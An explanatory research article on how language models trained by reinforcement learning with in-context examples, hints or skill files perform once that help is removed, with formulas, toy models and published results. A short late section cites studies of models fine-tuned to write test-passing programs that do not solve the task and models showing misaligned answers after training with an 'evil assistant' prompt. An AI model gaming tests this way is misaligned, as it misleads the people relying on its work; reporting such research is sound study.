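# Reliance on in-context examples after reinforcement learning: why a language model trained with demonstrations can do worse without them

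## What does it mean for a model to rely on examples in its prompt?

A language model often does a task better when its prompt contains a few solved examples. Developers who train models by reinforcement learning (repeated trial, with a reward for success) sometimes put such examples into the training prompts so that the model succeeds often enough to learn. Most people who later use the model type a question without examples, and the model may then lack some of the skill it showed in training. Researchers call this reliance, or dependence, on the examples.

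Researchers call the model a *policy*, meaning the probabilities it assigns to every possible response to a given prompt. This is written π(response | prompt), where the bar means "given". A *rollout* is one response sampled from the policy during training or, for an agent that acts in several steps, a whole interaction with its environment. An *exemplar* is a solved example of the task, placed in the prompt before the question. Many authors call it a demonstration or an in-context example. A prompt with exemplars is *few-shot*, and a prompt without any is *zero-shot*.

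Shreyas Sharma describes a simple case in a blog post. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a list of numbers to reach a target, such as making 139 from 36, 29, 95, 32, 4 and 15. Sharma trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, for 256 steps of 64 problems each. When the prompt only told it to reason step by step, the model settled on answers of under two sentences, which were in effect single guesses, and reward levelled off at about 0.4. Rewording the instruction made no real difference. Sharma then added one exemplar, a few short sentences long, which makes 150 from 25, 3 and 75 by trying 75 + 25, seeing that it doesn't work, and trying 25 × 3 + 75. With the exemplar, reward was about 0.8 after the same number of steps. Responses also became much longer than the exemplar, at about 22 sentences at step 64 and 15.5 at the end.

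Those two rewards come from two different models, each scored on the kind of prompt it trained on, so they don't show how the 0.8 model would score without the exemplar. It might still score 0.8 if it has *internalized* the habit of trying and checking, meaning that it no longer needs the exemplar to do so. It could also score 0.4 or less.

### How the reward changes the model

Countdown suits this kind of training because a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for training language models, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for the approach. A checking function scores the responses, replacing the learned model that earlier methods used. In the simplest version, a correct final answer gets 1 and anything else gets 0.

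Sharma's algorithm, and the usual one in this literature, is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which comes from Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*. For each question the policy produces a group of G rollouts. Each rollout i gets a reward rᵢ, and the algorithm converts the rewards into *advantages* by comparing them within the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

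Every token (a word or a piece of one) in a rollout is assigned that rollout's advantage. The update then makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more probable and those of below-average rollouts less probable, with limits on how far the policy may move. For example, if one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.6 and each of the other seven gets about −0.4. The older algorithm that GRPO modifies needed a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

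The reinforcement learning update raises the probability of a good response given the prompt that produced it, including the examples, so the gain may not carry over to a prompt without them.

If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. Such a group is a *zero-signal group*. *LEEPS* (2026), a paper on choosing training prompts, calls it a "zero-variance group", and *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "advantage collapse".

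How common are these groups? If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, then all G succeed with probability p^G and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that a group holds both successes and failures is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With G = 8 rollouts per question on a hard task where p = 0.01, the chance of eight failures is 0.99⁸, about 0.923, and the chance of eight successes is negligible, so only about 7.7% of groups carry any signal. With p = 0.3, the chance of eight failures drops to 0.7⁸, about 0.058, and 94% of groups carry signal. In a batch of 64 problems, about 60 would be useful instead of about 5. A developer could also reach 94% by leaving p at 0.01 and sampling more, but this would take about 284 rollouts per question.

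*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two variants of GRPO at many points during training and found that relative performance tended to be lower when a larger share of questions had only wrong rollouts (a correlation of −0.86). The correlation alone doesn't prove that the lack of learning signal from these questions caused the lower performance, because a weak model gets more questions entirely wrong whatever the cause of its weakness. Having fewer such questions is still desirable, because when all rollouts for a question get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

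### Why anyone trains with exemplars

Exemplars are an easy way to raise p, and Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) use them for this purpose in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*. For each of five puzzle tasks, they built a bank of 20 solved problems, each with a question, a worked chain of reasoning and an answer. During training, they placed two of these before a question with a probability that started at 0.5 and fell steadily to zero. They used this *withdrawal schedule*, a rule for reducing the help as training goes on, because they worried that a model that always saw exemplars might come to depend on them.

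Their scores for the untrained models give an idea of the benefit. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, sorted lists of words correctly 1.3% of the time with zero-shot prompts and 8.7% with few-shot prompts. For groups of eight, the formula then gives an increase in mixed groups from about 10% to about 52%, assuming all problems are equally hard. Uneven difficulty lowers both figures. But exemplars can help training only if they suit the task and the model. On ARC-1D, a puzzle about finding the rule behind rows of digits, the same model's score fell from 4.7% to 2.0% when exemplars were present.

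Examples help stronger models even less reliably. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested several models on reasoning problems with eight retrieved exemplars and mostly found scores equal to or below zero-shot scores. Examples can still help with unfamiliar tasks, even for a recent frontier model. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), a robot-controlling agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra placed a picture frame correctly in 1 of 20 attempts without a demonstration and in 13 of 20 with one. It installed a gear successfully in 3 of 20 attempts both with and without a demonstration.

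Zero-signal groups explain Sharma's result only loosely. The zero-shot run already had an average reward of about 0.4, and if every problem had a 0.4 chance of success, 98% of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures. The average may combine problems the model nearly always solved with problems it never solved. A likelier explanation is that the exemplar changed the kind of response the model produced. GRPO can only reinforce what the policy samples, so if the policy writes one guess and stops, there is no searching to reinforce.

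Another reason to train with demonstrations, unrelated to hard questions, is that a reward for the right final answer doesn't distinguish sound solutions from lucky ones. Mei, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations*, put a demonstration before every training rollout because, by their analysis, this shifts the weight of training towards well-reasoned solutions.

### Exemplars, hints and skill files

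In-context examples are one of several kinds of help a model can get, and much of the evidence on what happens when help is removed comes from studies of other kinds.

A *hint* is help with the question the model has to answer, such as a strategy or part of the solution. Xia and colleagues contrast two hints for an algebra problem. The first, "try factoring the left-hand side", suggests a strategy the model might have produced without help. The second writes out x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3), which completes the crucial step. An exemplar shows the solution to a different question, so the model still has to adapt the method to its own.

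A *skill file* is a set of written instructions for a type of task, placed in an agent's prompt. *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses files that hold general advice, such as how to explore and keep track of a goal, and procedures for particular categories of task. A skill file need not contain any solved examples. This is easy to miss in the paper's results, which use the label "Few-Shot" for an untrained model with skill files in its prompt.

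Hints have to be removed at deployment, because Xia and colleagues generate theirs with a second model that reads the reference solution, which users don't have for their own questions. Exemplars and skill files could stay. If a model does badly without its exemplar, a developer can leave the exemplar in, which may be sensible for a single narrow task. But this adds tokens to every call. In one of Lu and colleagues' tests, the same trained model used about 940 tokens of context per step with skill files and 490 without. Someone also has to find a suitable exemplar for whatever the user asks.

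Xia and colleagues also supply a way to measure dependence on help response by response. For a response τ to a question q with hint h, they define *hint reliance* as

log π(τ | q + h) − log π(τ | q),

and they average it over the correct responses that the model gives with the hint present. Zero means that the response is just as probable without the hint. A response that is 20 times as probable with the hint has a reliance of log 20, about 3. The same measure works for exemplars. It isn't interchangeable with a difference in test scores, since a model deprived of its hint may still reach the right answer by another route. The score then stays up although the hinted solution has become very improbable.

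### Three meanings of "degrade"

People who say that a model "degrades" without its exemplars may have any of three comparisons in mind.

People who say a model relies on examples in its prompt may mean that the trained model scores lower on zero-shot prompts than on few-shot prompts. The *removal gap* is the score with examples minus the score without them. They may instead mean that the model scores lower zero-shot than a model trained zero-shot with the same compute, in which case training with examples was the worse choice for anyone who will deploy the model without them. Or they may mean that training lowered the model's zero-shot score.

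The numbers in this table are invented, to show how the comparisons can come apart:

| Invented scores (%) | Tested with exemplars | Tested without exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35 | 30 |
| After training without exemplars | 62 | 60 |
| After training with exemplars | 80 | 65 |

The model in the bottom row scored 80 in training, with exemplars, and 65 in use, without them, so its removal gap is 15 points. Training with exemplars was still the right choice here, because 65 is higher than the 60 that zero-shot training achieved and more than twice the model's starting score of 30.

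Using exemplars can also hurt a model without creating a removal gap. If both numbers in the bottom row were 50, the gap would be zero, but the developer would still have lost 10 points by using exemplars. A model can fall below its starting point even if no exemplars are ever used. When Mei and colleagues applied ordinary zero-shot GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model that was already good at mathematics, its average over six benchmarks fell from 61.8 to 61.4.

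### The two-by-two test

The experiment in the lower two rows of the table would answer most of these questions. It trains one model with exemplars and one without, then tests both models on both kinds of prompt. The difference between the two scores in the exemplar-trained model's row is its removal gap. Comparing the two models' scores in the zero-shot column shows whether training with exemplars helped or hurt the model as people will use it. Finding out whether training did damage also requires testing the untrained model, which is an addition to the two-by-two design.

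Comparison with the untrained model also helps show how much of the removal gap came from training. Exemplars can help a model that never trained with them, as they did for the robot agent, which had 13 successes with them and 1 without, so a removal gap alone doesn't prove that training created reliance. In the invented table, the gap was 5 points before training, and it grew to 15 with exemplar training and shrank to 2 with zero-shot training. Only the 10-point increase should be attributed to training with exemplars. Even when the gap grows, the zero-shot score may have risen throughout training, but more slowly than the few-shot score.

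For a fair comparison, the two training runs should also use equal compute. Exemplars lengthen the prompt, so training with them takes more compute for the same number of steps. The difference can be small. In Mei and colleagues' GRPO runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a step took 462 seconds with exemplars and 457 without.

Published experiments tend to fill in only part of the table. Sharma reports one reward for training and scoring with the exemplar and another for training and scoring without it, so the effect of training can't be separated from the effect of the prompt. Mei and colleagues ran all their tests zero-shot. In the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, the average was 46.3 before training, 50.3 after zero-shot GRPO and 52.6 after GRPO with exemplars. The model trained with exemplars therefore did no worse than either comparison model, at least on those benchmarks, but the removal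 gap is unknown because the model wasn't tested with exemplars. Agashe and colleagues also tested their trained models only without exemplars. On word sorting, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 53.3% after plain GRPO and 75.7% after training with exemplars that were gradually withdrawn.

Lu and colleagues' results on skill files come closest to a full table. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with skill files, which they removed in stages, and tested it on 128 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Their comparison model, AgentOCR, was trained with reinforcement learning but without skill files.

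| WebShop accuracy (%) | Tested with skill files | Tested without skill files |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.4 | 6.3 |
| AgentOCR, trained without skill files | – | 56.3 |
| SKILL0, trained with skill files, then withdrawn | 64.1 | 66.4 |

Before training, skill files raised the model's score by 12 points. After training with withdrawal, the removal gap was −2.3 points, which is three of 128 tasks and is best read as no gap. The lead over AgentOCR without skill files is larger, at thirteen tasks. Filling in the empty cell would also show whether ordinary reinforcement learning would have made the skill files unnecessary anyway, or whether the model had to train with them and then have them withdrawn.

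## Why might skill learned with examples fail to carry over without them?

When every training prompt contains an exemplar, the model earns all of its reward on prompts that pair an exemplar e with a question q. Training therefore raises the average reward

J_few = E[r(τ)], with τ sampled from π(· | e, q),

where r(τ) is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and the average runs over the training questions. Someone who types only the question cares about

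J_zero = E[r(τ)], with τ sampled from π(· | q).

Both formulas use the same questions, checker and model weights, but J_few has no term for what the policy does when given q alone. A policy that solves every question when given an exemplar reaches the highest possible J_few, even if it solves none of them without one.

Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, make the same separation for hints, such as the first part of a solution, and call the mismatch the "off-context" problem. It affects every token of the update. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, write out the loss for GRPO with hints. In it, each rollout's advantage multiplies

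log π(token | question, hint, earlier tokens)

for every token of the response, so the hint is always part of the condition. Their formula also allows a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but the penalty compares the two models on the hinted prompt too. The loss therefore doesn't reward new skill on the bare question, and it doesn't protect the skill that the model already had there. The same holds for exemplars, with e in place of the hint.

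Developers can leave the hint's tokens out of the loss so that the model doesn't learn to write the hint. Agrawal and colleagues point out that this doesn't remove the mismatch, because the response's tokens still depend on the hint. Sampling responses with the hint and then simply raising their probability given the question alone doesn't work well either. When Liao and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, average accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 59.2% when they also included the hint in the update. The responses come from one distribution but the update treats them as samples from another, so it no longer follows the gradient of average reward either with or without the hint. A sound correction has to reweight the responses, as Agrawal and colleagues' method does.

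### Gains through shared weights

Training with exemplars can still improve zero-shot performance, because the same weights produce the answers to prompts with and without exemplars. If the policy were instead a lookup table, with a separate row of probabilities for every possible prompt and partial response, this training would change only the rows that begin with an exemplar. The rows for bare questions, and therefore the zero-shot score, would stay the same.

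Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, make this point about "tabular" reinforcement learning, but their experiments show that language models behave differently. They trained models only on problems that included the beginning of a correct solution as a hint, then tested them with beginnings of every length, including none. Scores rose first near the lengths used in training, then for shorter beginnings, and eventually for problems without a hint. When training used only very long beginnings, scores on problems without a hint took longer to improve, but they had measurably improved by 800 steps.

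So skill can carry over to prompts that the model never trained on, but this may happen late. A developer who watches only the training reward can't tell how much skill has carried over, because all of that reward comes from prompts with examples.

### A toy model of partial carry-over

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how a removal gap can grow while zero-shot performance improves.

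We can measure success by its *log-odds*, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the log-odds are a + b with an exemplar and a without one, then a represents skill the model can use on any prompt, and b represents what it can do only with an exemplar.

Suppose a starts at −3 and b at 4, and the exemplar is always present during training. Reward depends only on a + b, so the gradient is p(1 − p) for both, and they rise together. The table shows the results after each has risen by 1. The last two rows give the share of groups of eight rollouts that contain both successes and failures.

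| Toy model | Start | After a and b each rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the exemplar | 73% | 95% |
| Success without it | 5% | 12% |
| Gradient p(1 − p) with the exemplar | 0.197 | 0.045 |
| Gradient p(1 − p) without it | 0.045 | 0.105 |
| Mixed groups with the exemplar | 92% | 32% |
| Mixed groups without it | 32% | 64% |

Zero-shot success has more than doubled, but the gap between success with and without examples has grown from 68 points to 83. Half of the total rise in log-odds came from b, which has no effect on a question given without examples.

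More of the same training closes the gap slowly because the gradient shrinks as success on the rewarded prompts, which include the exemplar, nears 100%. Learning slows even though the model still fails 88% of the time without the exemplar. If a and b change at a rate proportional to the gradient, the second unit of a takes about six times as long as the first, and the third takes about 44 times as long as the first. Zero-shot success reaches 50% only after the third unit.

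Meanwhile, the bare question has become more useful for training. Its gradient has grown from 0.045 to 0.105, and the share of mixed groups has doubled. If the developer drops the exemplar after the first unit, the second takes about two-thirds as long as the first. Reaching 50% then takes about 15% less time than with zero-shot training from the beginning, and about one twenty-fifth of the time needed with the exemplar kept throughout.

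Starting with exemplars helps more on harder questions. With a = −6 and b = 7, the model again starts at 73% with the exemplar, but at 0.25% without it. Raising a from −6 to −5 then takes about 24 times as long with zero-shot training as with the exemplar. Early exemplars can therefore make later zero-shot training productive, even if they would be a poor choice for the whole run.

The exact speeds depend on the algorithm. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so in large groups the gradient is closer to the square root of p(1 − p). In the first stage, the gradient then falls from 0.44 to 0.21 with the exemplar and rises from 0.21 to 0.32 without it. The pattern is the same but less extreme.

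The equal split between a and b is also an assumption. If training changed only a, the whole rise in log-odds would carry over to zero-shot prompts. If it changed only b, zero-shot success would stay at 5%. A real model's weights don't divide neatly into these two parts, and the split probably varies with the task, the model and the kind of help.

### How the zero-shot score could fall

In the toy model, a never decreases, so the toy model can't explain why a language model would end up below its starting score. For a language model to get worse, training has to make it more likely to do something that helps with an exemplar and hurts without one.

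Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model can answer in two ways. It can follow the example's layout, which works 95% of the time with an example and never without one, or it can work the problem out from the beginning, which works 60% of the time in both cases. If it initially uses each method half the time, it scores 78% with the example and 30% without. Following the layout earns more reward when the example is present, so training makes it more common. Once the model follows the layout 90% of the time, it scores 92% with the example. If the habit carries over fully to prompts without an example, the zero-shot score falls to 6%. The shared weights cause this drop, since a lookup table with a separate entry for each prompt would have left the zero-shot score at 30%. Agrawal and colleagues also give a toy case in which training on guided prompts selects a policy that is useless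 on the original prompts.

A simpler problem is that a model can learn to write responses that refer to help the prompt no longer contains. Xia and colleagues found that when they introduced a hint with a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you:", the model began its responses with "Given the hint, ...". Such an opening is unlikely when the prompt contains no hint, and they observed that the model came to rely more on hints. They therefore appended the hint to the question without any introduction. A model trained with exemplars could similarly learn to write "using the same method as above" instead of stating the method. If it kept doing this on questions without exemplars, the phrase would refer to nothing, and the model would have skipped a step that it may have needed.

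Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *POPE*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on an equal mixture of unguided problems and guided ones, which included the opening of a human-written solution for the model to continue. In a second run, they told the model not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to any part of that opening. The second model solved more problems than the first with guidance but fewer without it, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. Its unguided solutions also had less in common with the guidance.

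This fits Qu and colleagues' explanation that restating and revisiting the early steps creates overlap between what the model does with guidance and what it could do alone. A response that starts halfway through a solution gives the model less practice at reaching that point. The effect may be weaker with exemplars, because an exemplar solves a different question and the model still has to write out the steps for its own question. The comparison was also between two training methods, so it doesn't show that either run left the model scoring lower than it did before training.

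Another possible cause is *interference*, where an update to the model's shared weights improves performance on some prompts but worsens it on others. Qu and colleagues studied one form of it by training a model on a hard problem and an easy one together. When the two were unrelated, the model improved quickly on the easy problem but learned the hard one much more slowly than when it trained on the hard one alone. A closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning of the hard one, and a guided version of the hard problem sped it up most.

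Interference is less likely between a few-shot and a zero-shot prompt for the same question than between unrelated problems, because the two prompts are closely related. Interference could still harm other tasks, or the zero-shot form of a task if the model handles it very differently from the few-shot form. The experiment also found only slower learning, not lost skill, so it makes a fall below the starting score plausible but does not demonstrate one.

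Model size may also matter. Agrawal and colleagues tested methods that train on guided prompts, which include part of the solution or a hint. They report that, at 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, the methods that didn't correct for the mismatch did worse than plain GRPO, and they conclude that carry-over depends on the model's capacity. These models may still have improved during training.

### A lower bound on success without help

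Reliance is the log-probability of a response with help minus its log-probability without help. It can be used to give a lower bound on the success rate without help. Xia and colleagues prove this for hints, but the proof doesn't depend on the help being a hint, so it also holds for in-context examples.

Let p_h be the probability of success with the help and p the probability without it. Write P_h(τ) and P(τ) for the probability of a particular response τ on each prompt. If τ is correct, the rules of conditional probability give

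P_h(τ) = p_h · P_h(τ | correct) and P(τ) = p · P(τ | correct).

Dividing the first by the second and taking logarithms gives the reliance of that response:

log(P_h(τ) / P(τ)) = log(p_h / p) + log(P_h(τ | correct) / P(τ | correct)).

Now average over the correct responses that the model gives with help. The left side becomes the average reliance, ρ. The first term on the right is the same for every response. The average of the second is a *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Call it D. Then

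ρ = log(p_h / p) + D.

A KL divergence is never negative, so ρ is at least log(p_h / p), and rearranging gives the bound:

p ≥ p_h · exp(−ρ).

For example, if the model succeeds half the time with help and its average reliance is 2, then its success rate without help, p, is at least 0.5 × exp(−2), or about 6.8%.

The true success rate without help, p, could be much higher than 6.8%. It is exactly 6.8% when D is zero, which happens if the model's correct responses follow the same distribution with and without help. If D is 1, p is about 18%. If D is 2, p is 50%, and removing the help doesn't lower the success rate at all. Low reliance therefore guarantees that the model keeps most of its success without help, though a model with high reliance may still succeed.

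Reliance and the removal gap can move in opposite directions. If each question in the first toy model has only one correct response, D is zero and reliance is log(p_h / p). During the first stage of training, reliance falls from 2.7 to 2.1 because zero-shot success grows by a larger factor than few-shot success, while the removal gap grows by 15 points. A developer who tracked only one of these measures would misjudge how the model was changing.

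Agrawal and colleagues prove a related result that shows where the bound loses information. Over correct responses sampled with help, the average of the ratio P(τ) / P_h(τ) is exactly p / p_h, provided that every response possible without help is also possible with it. Reliance is minus the logarithm of this ratio, and averaging logarithms gives more weight to very small ratios. By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of the average logarithm is at most the average ratio, which leads to the same bound.

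The model's actual success rate without help can be much higher than the bound. Suppose that, of ten correct responses that are equally common with help, nine are a thousand times less probable without it and the tenth is just as probable. The average ratio is about 0.1, so with p_h = 0.5 the model succeeds about 5% of the time alone, while the bound guarantees only 0.1%. However, the exact formula is hard to use in practice because its result can depend almost entirely on a few rare responses that a small sample may miss.

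The bound also describes the model before any update. Both p and p_h are computed with the same weights, and the proof involves no gradient, so the bound doesn't show how much an update with help will change p. It is reasonable to expect more carry-over from reinforcing responses that are already plausible without help, and Xia and colleagues use this idea to train a model that writes hints. However, that expectation needs separate evidence.

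The bound becomes weak for long responses because reliance adds up over tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more probable with the help, the total reliance is about 10, and with p_h = 0.5 the bound guarantees a success rate of only about 0.002%. Xia and colleagues therefore divide reliance by the length of the response, which gives 0.01 in this example. This makes long and short responses easier to compare, but it no longer gives a bound. Putting 0.01 into the formula would give a success rate of at least 49.5%, which the proof doesn't support.

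### A parallel in supervised fine-tuning

Some researchers deliberately use this failure to carry over. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish on test prompts without that line, though it still often wrote in capitals. They suggest that the line already makes Spanish likely, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Similarly, the toy model's gradient shrinks once the exemplar makes success nearly certain.

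An in-context example can have this effect too. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on programs that passed a given test without solving the task. Adding an example of such a program to the training prompts was among the most effective ways to keep the model from writing them later. But a trait learned with a training prompt can still appear without it. The same paper defines k as the change in a trait without the training prompt divided by the change with it. For GPT-4.1 mini, k was consistently close to 1 on traits such as playfulness and empathy, so most of the change carried over.

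Wanted traits can also become tied to the training prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, taught models pairs of traits, such as answering in French and being playful. In some set-ups, training with a fixed prompt unrelated to either trait made the traits weaker when the prompt was removed. A fixed prompt asking for playfulness also suppressed the French, and training with thousands of rephrasings of that prompt instead brought most of the French back. In the set-up with Spanish and capitals, however, irrelevant prompts made the traits carry over better. If exemplars work similarly, using the same one on every prompt may tie a skill to it more tightly than using many different ones.

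A trait that seems to be missing may also reappear under another prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every training prompt. The models gave misaligned answers under several other system prompts, including a benign one. A poor zero-shot score could likewise mean that the model has the skill but the question alone doesn't elicit it. These results all come from supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce responses that someone else chose. Reinforcement learning on the model's own responses may behave differently.

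## What happens when help that was present throughout training is removed?

Lu and colleagues provide the clearest measurement from reinforcement learning, although the help they removed was a set of skill files and not solved examples. They trained an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small vision-language model, to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game. When the full set of files stayed in the prompt throughout training, the agent's success rate fell by 12.3 percentage points once the files were removed.

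The set has six files. The general file includes the rule to search every plausible place once before going back to any. The heating file includes the order of steps at the microwave: open the door, put the object in, then heat it. The files are in the prompt at every step of a task, so the agent never has to remember them.

In a second run, Lu and colleagues again allowed six files throughout, but dropped any that weren't helping. Removing the files after that run lowered the score by 13.3 points. The table gives the results by type of task, next to those of an agent that trained without any files.

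| ALFWorld success (%) | Trained without files | Trained with files, tested with them | Trained with files, tested without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place | 95.7 | 90.4 | 90.3 |
| Look at an object under a lamp | 67.8 | 69.4 | 55.9 |
| Clean and place | 80.1 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| Heat and place | 63.6 | 95.2 | 25.8 |
| Cool and place | 83.2 | 74.1 | 36.7 |
| Place two objects | 61.1 | 81.3 | 85.7 |
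| Average | 78.9 | 85.9 | 72.6 |

The untrained model scored 23.8% with files and 17.6% without, a gap of 6.2 points, so training with files roughly doubled the gap. The agent that had files throughout training scored 72.6% without them, 6.3 points lower than the agent that never had any. Training without files would therefore have been the better choice for deployment without them. But 72.6% is still about four times the untrained model's score without files.

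Results varied widely between tasks. Success at heating fell by 69 points and success at cooling by 37, while cleaning and placing two objects went slightly better without the files. On those two tasks, the agent also beat the one that trained without files, by 20 and 25 points. Lu and colleagues don't explain why success held up for cleaning but not for heating, even though the files describe a fixed order of actions for both. Each task type makes up only part of the test, so these scores are less certain than the averages across all tasks.

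On long tasks, a small loss of skill can also cause a large drop in the success rate. Suppose a task needs 20 correct actions in a row. An agent that gets each action right 98% of the time finishes 67% of such tasks, and one that does so 94% of the time finishes 29%. The agent may therefore have kept most of what it knew about heating and lost one necessary step.

### Withdrawing files according to their usefulness

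SKILL0, Lu and colleagues' own method, starts with all the files and takes them away during training. Before training begins, they set aside some tasks for validation and match a group of them to each file, so that the heating file has its own heating tasks. Training then runs in three equal stages. The prompt may contain up to six files in the first stage, three in the second and none in the third. During the first two stages, the algorithm does the following every ten training steps:

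1. It runs the current model on each file's validation tasks, once with files in the prompt and once without. The file's usefulness is the first success rate minus the second.
2. It drops every file whose usefulness is zero or negative.
3. It ranks the remaining files by usefulness.
4. It keeps the highest-ranked files, up to the limit for that stage.

If five files had usefulness scores of 20, 12, 5, 2 and −3 points in the second stage, the algorithm would drop the fifth because it is unhelpful and the fourth because there is no room for it.

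In the published algorithm, the run "with files" uses every file still active, not just the one under test. Usefulness therefore measures the removal gap on one type of task, and a weak file can get credit for help that another file provided.

Lu and colleagues also trained agents with parts of the method changed:

| Files during training | Tested with files (%) | Tested without files (%) | Change on removal |
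|---|---|---|---|
| Up to six throughout | 85.9 | 72.6 | −13.3 |
| Six, three, none (SKILL0) | 86.3 | 87.9 | +1.6 |
| SKILL0 without dropping unhelpful files | 81.6 | 78.9 | −2.7 |
| SKILL0 with random selection instead of ranking | 76.6 | 62.9 | −13.7 |
| Six, four, two, one, none | 70.3 | 71.1 | +0.8 |
| None throughout | – | 78.9 | – |

SKILL0's agent did slightly better without the files than with them. It also scored 9 points higher than the agent that never had files, so the files helped in training even though the finished agent didn't need them.

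Withdrawing the files during training did not by itself prevent a gap between performance with and without them. When the files were chosen at random, the agent's success rate was 76.6% with them and 62.9% without them, 16 points below that of the agent that never had files. On heating tasks, the rate fell from 86.7% to 25%. Lu and colleagues say that random selection replaced only the ranking step, which implies that this agent also spent the last third of its training without files.

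A shortage of learning signal doesn't easily explain this failure. At 25% success, about 90% of groups of eight rollouts would contain both successes and failures if the tasks were equally hard, so the agent should have been able to learn heating during the last stage. Lu and colleagues conclude that keeping the helpful files prevents a superficial dependence on the prompt, but they don't show how a random choice produces that dependence.

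*SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in SKILL0 that may be relevant. In a given update, SKILL0 samples all rollouts for a task with the same files in the prompt, so a success that depended on a file earns the same credit as one the agent could have achieved without the files. The usefulness test affects which files stay, but not which successes the update reinforces.

An agent can have a small removal gap and still perform poorly. The run with five stages had practically no gap, but it scored 71.1% without files, well below the 78.9% of the agent that never had any. Lu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds for removing only a few files at a time, because abrupt changes to the prompt could make the advantages unreliable. The five-stage schedule never removed more than two files at once, whereas SKILL0 removes three, so the result goes against their argument.

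SKILL0's advantage over training without files also disappeared after modest changes. One was to stop dropping unhelpful files. Another was to test usefulness every 20 steps instead of every ten, which lowered the score from 87.9% to 78.1%. Lu and colleagues report one figure per setting and no range over repeated runs, so it is hard to know how much of these differences is due to chance. Lin and colleagues provide a rough check. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they list SKILL0 at 85.9% on ALFWorld, averaged over five runs, while Lu and colleagues report 89.8%. The two teams used different versions of the model, which could account for the difference. If results can vary by about 4 points, SKILL0's gain of 1.6 points when the files were removed is best read as no change, while the losses of 12 to 14 points are probably real.

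### Why usefulness rose and then fell

During SKILL0's training, the measured usefulness of the files started low, rose and then fell back towards zero on every type of task. It started low because the untrained model couldn't make much use of written advice. The model then earned its rewards on prompts that contained files and got better at following the files' advice, so its score with files rose faster than its score without them. Later, the score without files caught up. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking limit on files, which forced the model to practise with fewer and finally with none.

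A fall in the files' usefulness doesn't prove that withdrawing them caused it. Success with files can't exceed 100%, so continued improvement without them must eventually narrow the gap. In the toy model of partial carry-over, this happens even if the exemplar never leaves the prompt. The gap grows early on, then shrinks from 83 points to 72 after the second unit of learning and 50 after the third. Fewer files also remain active as SKILL0's training proceeds, so removing them takes away less help.

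The final scores are better evidence for withdrawing the files. The agent that kept its files throughout training still had a gap of 13.3 points at the end. SKILL0's agent had no gap, even when Lu and colleagues restored the files for the test.

### A gap without a loss

*SIRI* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured another removal gap in WebShop, the simulated online shop. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote its own skills by summarizing its successful attempts. Each skill was a short strategy with a note on when to use it. During this phase of training, the agent attempted each task both with and without skills in the prompt, and the algorithm kept the skills that raised the success rate.

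At the end of the phase, the agent succeeded at 80.5% of tasks with skills and 71.9% without them, a gap that He and colleagues describe as critical overreliance. However, an agent trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm but never given skills reached 72.8%, so training with skills made little difference to how well the agent did without them.

This result is milder than the one in ALFWorld, where the agent with constant files ended up worse than the agent without any. Regular practice without skills may have protected He and colleagues' agent, though the tasks, model and skills also differed. A later phase trained the agent to produce the helpful actions without the skills in its prompt, and its score without skills then reached 81.3%.

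### Looking for help that isn't there

Some models keep trying to use help after it is removed. *SkillCore* (2026) compared fine-tuning on records of agents using skills with fine-tuning on the same records after the skill text was removed. The test prompts contained no skill text. Qwen3-8B tried to call a skill in 16.7% of cases before training, 44.5% after training with the text and 2.6% after training without it. The larger Qwen2.5-72B showed the same pattern, with rates of 33.6%, 59.5% and 0.9%.

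The quality of the work also fell. The 72-billion-parameter model won 62.4% of pairwise comparisons with the original model after training without the skill text, but only 35.1% after training with it.

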